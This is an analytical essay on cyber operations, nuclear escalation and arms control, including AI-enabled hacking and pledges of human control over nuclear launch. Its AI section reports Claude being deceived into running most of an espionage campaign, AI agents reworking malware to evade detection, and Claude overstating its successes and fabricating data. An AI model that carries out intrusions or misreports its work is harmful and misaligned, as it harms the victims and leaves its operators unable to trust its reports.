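*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) adds evidence from 394 runs of a wargame with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action and could change it after hearing any threats from the others. Threats were as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack. But players seldom made threats against cyber operations, apparently because they regarded hacking as inevitable.

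RUSI writes that no state has yet answered a cyber attack with conventional force. There is at least one partial exception. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

If none of the 433 incidents led to an armed response, and each was an independent test, the true rate of armed response is probably below about 0.7 per cent, because a higher rate would leave less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. That is fairly reassuring about ordinary incidents, but the calculation leaves out incidents unlike those in the data, operations that nobody discovered, and operations that the victim chose to hide.

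Specialists draw opposite policy conclusions from this record. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Small and Unthreatening*, wants the United States to carry out more offensive cyber operations as an alternative to force, because even notorious malware outbreaks did less lasting financial damage than people feared. The Cato paper warns that a more aggressive American policy could end the restraint that makes the figures look so good. This warning is more persuasive than Johansmeyer's argument, because the data come from years when Washington mostly authorised such operations sparingly.

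### How spying could look like a first strike

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, is concerned with a much rarer event, an intrusion into the networks that serve nuclear weapons. James Acton argues that it could cause inadvertent escalation even if the intruder only wanted reassurance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis or conventional war, a state breaks into a network connected with its rival's nuclear forces, perhaps only to see whether the rival is preparing to fire.
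2. The rival discovers the intrusion and knows that some of its defences have failed. A state that hides missiles from satellites seldom learns whether the hiding has worked.
3. Its engineers cannot quickly tell whether the malicious software only copies data or could also block a launch order. Even if it only copies data, the intruder might use the same opening to install something worse.
4. The leaders have to respond before the engineers finish. They may fear that the intruder is locating their missiles for an attack, or is about to cut them off from their forces.
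5. They send mobile missiles out of their bases, make nuclear threats or, in the extreme case, use a nuclear weapon while they still can.

Software written to attack conventional forces could spread into a nuclear network by accident, particularly where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. All the nuclear powers except Britain have aircraft or missiles that can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Attackers can't easily test in advance whether their software will spread this way, because a cyber weapon usually has to fit one particular target and stops working once the victim has seen it.

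The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. In a war with China, Washington might find Russian or North Korean software in a nuclear network and assume it was Chinese.

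Acton warns that fear of cyberattack can be dangerous even when no intrusion has occurred. A government that believes its rival can attack without leaving a trace may treat a broken component as an attack. Operators may encourage this because blaming a hacker is more comfortable than admitting a mistake. The same fear could make weapons less safe in peacetime. A state might remove the electronic locks on its warheads in case someone hacked them, or let junior officers fire without orders in case communications failed.

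Jacquelyn Schneider adds in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that altering data is probably more dangerous than cutting it off. A modern warning network has many sensors, so losing a few does little harm. But if false data entered the centre that combines their readings, officers might stop trusting any of its reports. Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce accidents, but an attacker would then know exactly which network to hit to stop a nuclear response.

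### Whether past restraint covers the nuclear case

These two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to because they concern different targets. Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, finds that secrecy usually gives governments room to de-escalate, except when an operation threatens nuclear command and control. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) draws a similar distinction between ordinary rivalry, in which cyber operations may relieve pressure, and acute crises, in which governments may be tempted to use them early because they work best as a surprise.

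The closest known precedent is the Obama administration's attempt to disrupt North Korean missile tests by interfering with their command and guidance systems. North Korea did not respond with force, which is somewhat reassuring. But the tests took place in peacetime, and Pyongyang may not have known why some of them failed. Because there is no publicly known case of a nuclear power finding a rival inside its command network during a war, the 0.7 per cent estimate is almost no help in judging that danger.

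Acton's chain of events is also open to doubt. He admits that a "kill switch" for a whole arsenal is fanciful and that a cyber attack could at best delay a launch. Three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, judged that Russia's nuclear command systems were too isolated for hackers to reach. In Schneider's wargame, players who knew that their own command network was vulnerable did not rush to fire. A nuclear attack in response to malware alone therefore seems unlikely. A frightened government seems more likely to disperse its missiles, a move its rival would see and have to interpret.

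Some of Acton's remedies don't require agreement with a rival. He wants the president to personally approve any operation against another country's nuclear networks, after hearing from people who study how foreign leaders think. A state could also stop recording where its mobile missiles are, so that hackers couldn't steal their locations. The US Navy already does this with submarines on patrol, whose positions only their crews know.

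### Intrusions run largely by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using its model Claude against about 30 targets, including technology firms and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours searching a network and writing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

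Russian groups have adopted similar methods. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports that Google found Russian military hackers using AI to write malicious software against Ukrainian targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested the group's software against security products and rebuilt it until the products could not detect it. The group also took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach travelling officials and drone makers. People still chose the targets and adjusted the instructions.

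All of this was spying, and none of it is known to have involved nuclear forces, but it is relevant to several steps in Acton's argument. Anthropic's investigators say they can no longer use an attack's sophistication to infer who is behind it, because lone criminals now run campaigns that recently needed a skilled team. A government that found an advanced intrusion in a nuclear network could once have narrowed the suspects to a few states. It would now have to consider more suspects, at least until investigators found other clues.

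An AI agent that explores a network on its own could also enter a system that its operators meant to avoid, and it may misreport what it finds. In the Chinese campaign, Claude often overstated its successes and sometimes fabricated data, such as passwords that did not work. A spy agency that received a false report of launch preparations from such an agent would be worse off than if it had not looked.

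The risk of a dangerous misunderstanding also grows with the number of intrusions. As an illustration, if each intrusion a government finds in its nuclear networks during a crisis had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, and the risks were independent, finding 20 would raise the chance of at least one misunderstanding to about 18 per cent. AI makes intrusions easier, so governments may have to deal with more of them at once. It could also help the victim by identifying an intruder's software in minutes, before leaders have to act. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying wide access to the AI abilities that most help attackers, to give defenders a head start.

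### Finding and repairing software flaws

AI can quickly find ways to break into computer systems. In the Chinese campaign, Claude discovered weaknesses in the targets' systems by itself. Anthropic also describes criminals racing to exploit publicly known flaws before victims fix them. Unusual systems used to have some protection because few hackers understood them, but AI can now explain them to an attacker.

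The same ability can help defenders, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, but only if someone fixes the flaws they find. Military networks often include old equipment that engineers cannot fix quickly without taking it out of service.

A state that has spent years hiding software in a rival's networks may lose it when the rival fixes the flaw it depends on. If that state expects war, rapid repair would give it a reason to use the software before that happens. Vulnerable missiles create the same pressure, although losing access to a power grid is much less frightening than losing a nuclear deterrent.

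### An attack no government ordered

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which the Chinese commentary on loss of control discussed, began as a test of OpenAI's models, and no government ordered it. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* mentions more than one hack by swarms of AI agents and says OpenAI had reportedly known about the latest one for some time before it became public.

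The victim was another company, and OpenAI, an American firm, could explain what had happened. If the agents had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe OpenAI's explanation, which would have been less credible if it came late. Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected that the American government was using a private laboratory as cover. This would be accidental escalation, as the term is used for the false alarms of 1980, and it could begin in a company with no military purpose and no direct contact with the other side.

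### Influence campaigns and forged media

Hacking and influence campaigns often go together. In the data that the Modern War Institute describes, 22.4 per cent of cyber operations up to 2020 had an information campaign attached. Google has found that influence operators, like spies and criminals, are using AI in more autonomous ways (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). But the study of Russian accounts in 2016 suggests that sending more messages does not necessarily change more minds.

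In a crisis, a forgery needs to fool people for only a short time, and far fewer of them than in an election campaign. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian news site to show a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, Ukrainians had been warned to expect it, and Zelensky quickly answered with a video of his own. In June 2023 hackers broke into Russian radio and television stations near the Ukrainian border and broadcast a fake speech by Vladimir Putin announcing martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin soon said the speech was fake.

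Neither forgery changed the course of the war, partly because the real leaders could reply at once. The Russian speech is more worrying because genuine stations broadcast it, and foreign intelligence services watch for general mobilisation as a sign of war. Better forgeries would take longer to expose. An officer in another capital who heard such a speech during a nuclear crisis could check it against satellite pictures, but asking Moscow would be quickest.

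## Agreements and crisis communication, then and now

Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963. In 1983 it was still a teleprinter link that carried typed messages, and there is no public record of either leader using it during Able Archer. Reagan did not know there was anything to explain, and Soviet leaders who suspected a surprise attack were unlikely to ask Washington about it. The danger fell over the next few years mainly because the two governments began to talk, and most of the agreements came later.

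### How the two sides stepped back after 1983

On 11 November 1983, the last day of Able Archer, Reagan told the Japanese parliament that a nuclear war could never be won and must never be fought. Two months later he gave a conciliatory television address, which Jack Matlock helped to draft. He ended it by imagining a Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering from the same rainstorm. In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add a fax link to the direct line. Arms talks resumed in Geneva in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. The war scare may have sped up this change without causing it, because George Shultz, the secretary of state, had been urging Reagan to talk to Moscow since early 1983.

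In a joint statement at Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that neither side would seek military superiority. The statement directly addressed the Soviet fear of a first strike, but a government planning one could also have signed it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 provided better evidence. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, including the Pershing IIs and the SS-20s. Because the treaty banned whole classes of missile, an inspector needed to find only one to establish a violation. Checking was still hard because the Soviet Union could go on building the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at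 Votkinsk and could X-ray containers as they left.

American and Soviet ships repeatedly harassed and sometimes hit each other in the 1960s. In the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the two navies accepted rules against aiming guns at each other's ships, dropping objects in their path or shining searchlights at their bridges. Naval officers reviewed complaints in private at yearly meetings, which continued through the early 1980s. The rules governed how ships behaved but not where they went, so they did not prevent the American operations near Soviet borders that alarmed Moscow.

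| Agreement | How it works | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Accident measures, 1971 | Each side warns the other at once of an unexplained nuclear incident, or of unidentified objects or interference on its warning systems that could lead to war | In force |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Rules for ships and aircraft, with regular meetings between the navies | In force, though military contacts have shrunk since 2014 |
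| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, 1987 | Offices in Washington and Moscow exchange notices over a dedicated link | In use in November 2024 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Both sides destroy a class of missile and admit inspectors | Ended in 2019 |
| Missile launch notification, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | Russia said in 2023 that it would go on giving notice |

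The risk-reduction centres are probably the most useful arrangement still in place from the 1980s. Russia used them to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Dnipro in 2024, although the 1988 agreement does not clearly cover a missile of that range. A notice helps only if it reaches the people monitoring for launches. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they identified the rocket.

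China takes part in almost none of these arrangements. It has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, but is not known to have a similar agreement with the United States. Perry World House (2026) notes that China tested a missile in the Pacific in July, its third such test since the 1980s.

### Pledges of human control

Britain and France gave the same pledge as the United States in 2022, covering both a nuclear decision and the information behind it. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but the leaders signed no joint document. Their wording covers only the decision, not the information behind it.

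Perry World House writes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The Lima statement is at most a partial exception, since it is not legally binding and does not define control.

The United States also leads the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 governments had endorsed by late 2024. These governments promise to test their systems, train users to resist automation bias and keep the ability to switch the systems off. Neither China nor Russia has joined. The first version, in February 2023, included a paragraph calling for human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the final text nine months later.

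Russia has made no comparable public pledge about nuclear weapons. Under its nuclear doctrine, only the president can decide to use them, which is a kind of human control, but the doctrine does not cover what Perimeter may do if he is dead. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should control such weapons but insisted that each state should decide how.

### The 2026 summits

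Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written versions, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, whereas theorists use it for far more capable systems. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though China's one-page statement gave few details.

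The incident channel resembles the 1971 agreement on accidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. But two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel would also depend on private companies, which own most of the models, whereas governments owned the missiles. A company like OpenAI would have to tell Washington about a runaway test before Washington could tell Beijing.

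Crisis communication would also depend on Beijing answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Soviet and American officers kept meeting about incidents at sea even when relations were at their worst, while China has tended to suspend military contacts to show displeasure.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), on the Chinese government's website, gives the full text and confirms the Russian media report that the three leaders reaffirmed the 1985 formula. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The White House published the declaration the same day, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the Kremlin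 did too, according to RIA Novosti. The text does not mention AI and leaves out the 1985 promise not to seek military superiority.

*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders announced no arms-control commitments and set no date for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was neither ambitious nor binding. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) dismisses it as a recycled vow. Croucher has a point, because all five of the long-recognised nuclear powers issued the same sentence in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and began making nuclear threats. In 1985 the sentence mattered largely because two years of hard bargaining followed it.

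What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI that day is less certain. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. That is a proposal about AI in general, and the account records no reply from Trump. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

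| Statement | Governments | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | United States, China | Each government's written account |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Each government's written account |
| Nuclear war cannot be won; dialogue on nuclear risks, 19 November 2026 | United States, Russia, China | Joint text |
| AI always under human control, 19 November 2026 | China | Xi's words in the Chinese account |
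| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI, 20 November 2026 | United States, China | Bessent's television interview |

American and Russian negotiators have not publicly begun talks to replace New START. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* reported no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads since the treaty expired. The day after the Shenzhen declaration, Ryabkov played down the chance of early negotiations. The promised dialogue could still start without them, since governments can discuss hotlines and launch notices without agreeing to limit anything.

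Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat. The United States had proposed a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks are held under a convention on conventional weapons, so even a strong text would probably not cover nuclear command systems.

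### What inspectors could check

All the proposals for going further meet the same obstacle, which is that a government can change software without anyone outside noticing. An invented example shows how much this matters. Let *v* be the share of the year during which a forbidden item is present at a site, and *n* the number of surprise inspections there on randomly chosen days. Then

chance that an inspector is present at the same time as the item = 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*

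A banned missile that stays at a site all year will be there for the first inspection, but a program that a government installs only for a two-week crisis is there for about 4 per cent of the year. Ten inspections at random times would have about a 32 per cent chance of coinciding with it. The real chance of finding it would be lower, because inspectors might not recognise the program and a government on the edge of war might not let them in.

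Engineers could compute a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A matching fingerprint would show that a particular computer was running the approved version, but not that this computer was the one connected to the missiles. Nuclear powers would be reluctant to allow even this check, because an inspector who understood a rival's command network would also know how to attack it.

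One precedent for a nuclear promise that depends on software is the 1994 agreement between Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had done it, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement was a harmless gesture of goodwill, but planners could not rely on it.

### The Rome Declaration and a binding promise

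In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued the Rome Declaration, which urges governments not to integrate AI recklessly into nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association supports it and thinks the major nuclear powers should start with a formal, ideally binding, commitment to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also calls this principle insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to account.

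Nobody could verify such a commitment by inspecting code. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a launch crew has to turn a physical key, but not whether the order came from a president or a program. The promise may still be worth having because most leaders want to keep it, and an officer ordered to connect a model to the launch system could cite a treaty when he objected. It would be weakest in a country that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, since that country would be most tempted to break it. It also would not protect against a president who decides to launch because of a false warning.

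Perry World House is more hopeful than most about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that negotiators could refer to commercial firms' testing practices, which are already partly public. Both points make rules easier to write, but they help much less with verifying what AI a military uses in its nuclear systems.

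### Rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems in 2021, modelled on the one for incidents at sea. It could require uncrewed ships and aircraft to identify themselves as uncrewed, keep a minimum distance from other countries' forces and stay out of agreed areas.

This is the easiest of the proposals to verify, because the other side can see what a vehicle does without knowing why. If a drone ship comes too close, the navy it approached has the radar track and probably video. There is also plenty to regulate. A Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines in 2016, and a Russian fighter collided with an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea in 2023. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the day after the collision.

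The older agreement also worked because a navy could discipline a reckless captain. With an autonomous vehicle, the navy would have to find and correct the fault, and its rival could judge the repair only by watching whether the dangerous behaviour stopped. A later software update could change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, so years of good conduct would be weaker evidence of how the fleet will behave than they are for a human crew.

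### Technical barriers in command systems

Kimball also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A simple firebreak might let data flow out of a nuclear network but stop AI systems from sending commands into it. A government could build this barrier in hardware, which is harder to alter unnoticed than software, but a rival would still have to trust the government's word that there is no other route into the network.

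Each side would be safer with its own firebreak whatever the other did, so talking about firebreaks would be worthwhile even without verification. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke openly about the electronic locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The Soviet Union gained nothing by leaving its own weapons unlocked. A firebreak would stop a machine from passing on an order, but an official frightened by the machine's false report could still give one.

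### More time to decide

Longer decision times would help with that problem because officials could check the report. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. That declaration would be as hard to verify as a promise about software, but some ways of slowing a launch are physical. A government could store warheads away from their missiles, as China traditionally did, or block the silo doors so that opening them would take hours. Inspectors could confirm either measure, and satellites might detect crews starting to undo it.

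In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union both lowered the alert status of some of their nuclear forces without waiting for a treaty. George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 land-based missiles off alert, and Gorbachev responded by standing down about 500 Soviet missiles.

Critics answer that a crisis could start a race to put the warheads back on missiles, and that each side would take the other's haste as preparation for an attack. This objection is serious for a country that depends on silos, but weaker for one with submarines at sea, which could retaliate even if its silo missiles were slow to launch. The trend is towards faster launch, though, since the Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launch on warning.

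### The case for an American automated response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists who taught and wrote about nuclear strategy for the Air Force, drew the opposite conclusion from short warning times. In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, they argued that cruise missiles and gliding missiles could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and send the order, and that an enemy who expected to kill the leadership before it could respond might be tempted to try. They proposed that the United States consider an automated system based on AI that would detect an attack and direct the forces using responses the president had chosen in advance.

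The proposal is less extreme than its reputation suggests. The president would still set the policy, and a threat of retaliation that survives his death may deter an attack aimed at killing him, which is also the best argument for Perimeter. But Perimeter, in the usual account, detects nuclear explosions that have already happened. A system meant to help when leaders have too few minutes to decide would probably have to act on warning of an attack, before any explosion.

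The improved warning system in the earlier invented example gives a false alarm about once in 27 years. If retaliation were automatic, an accidental nuclear war would start about that often. Suppose retaliation also required an alarm from a second, independent system that gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Both systems would then give a false alarm on the same day about once in 27,000 years. But if one in 100 of the first system's false alarms came from a flaw that also triggered the second, the interval would fall to about 2,500 years, and nobody could measure that overlap without waiting for false alarms to happen. All these figures assume peacetime conditions.

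Critics replied that the United States does not need to risk letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Its submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington, and the law already provides a line of successors who could order them to fire hours or days later. If that chain looks fragile, more protected communications would strengthen it without automating the launch decision. An automated system would also be hard to explain to Moscow and Beijing, which could not verify that Washington had switched it off or that it would ignore a false alarm. Jack Shanahan, the general then running the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces but said in 2019 that he paused at nuclear command and control.
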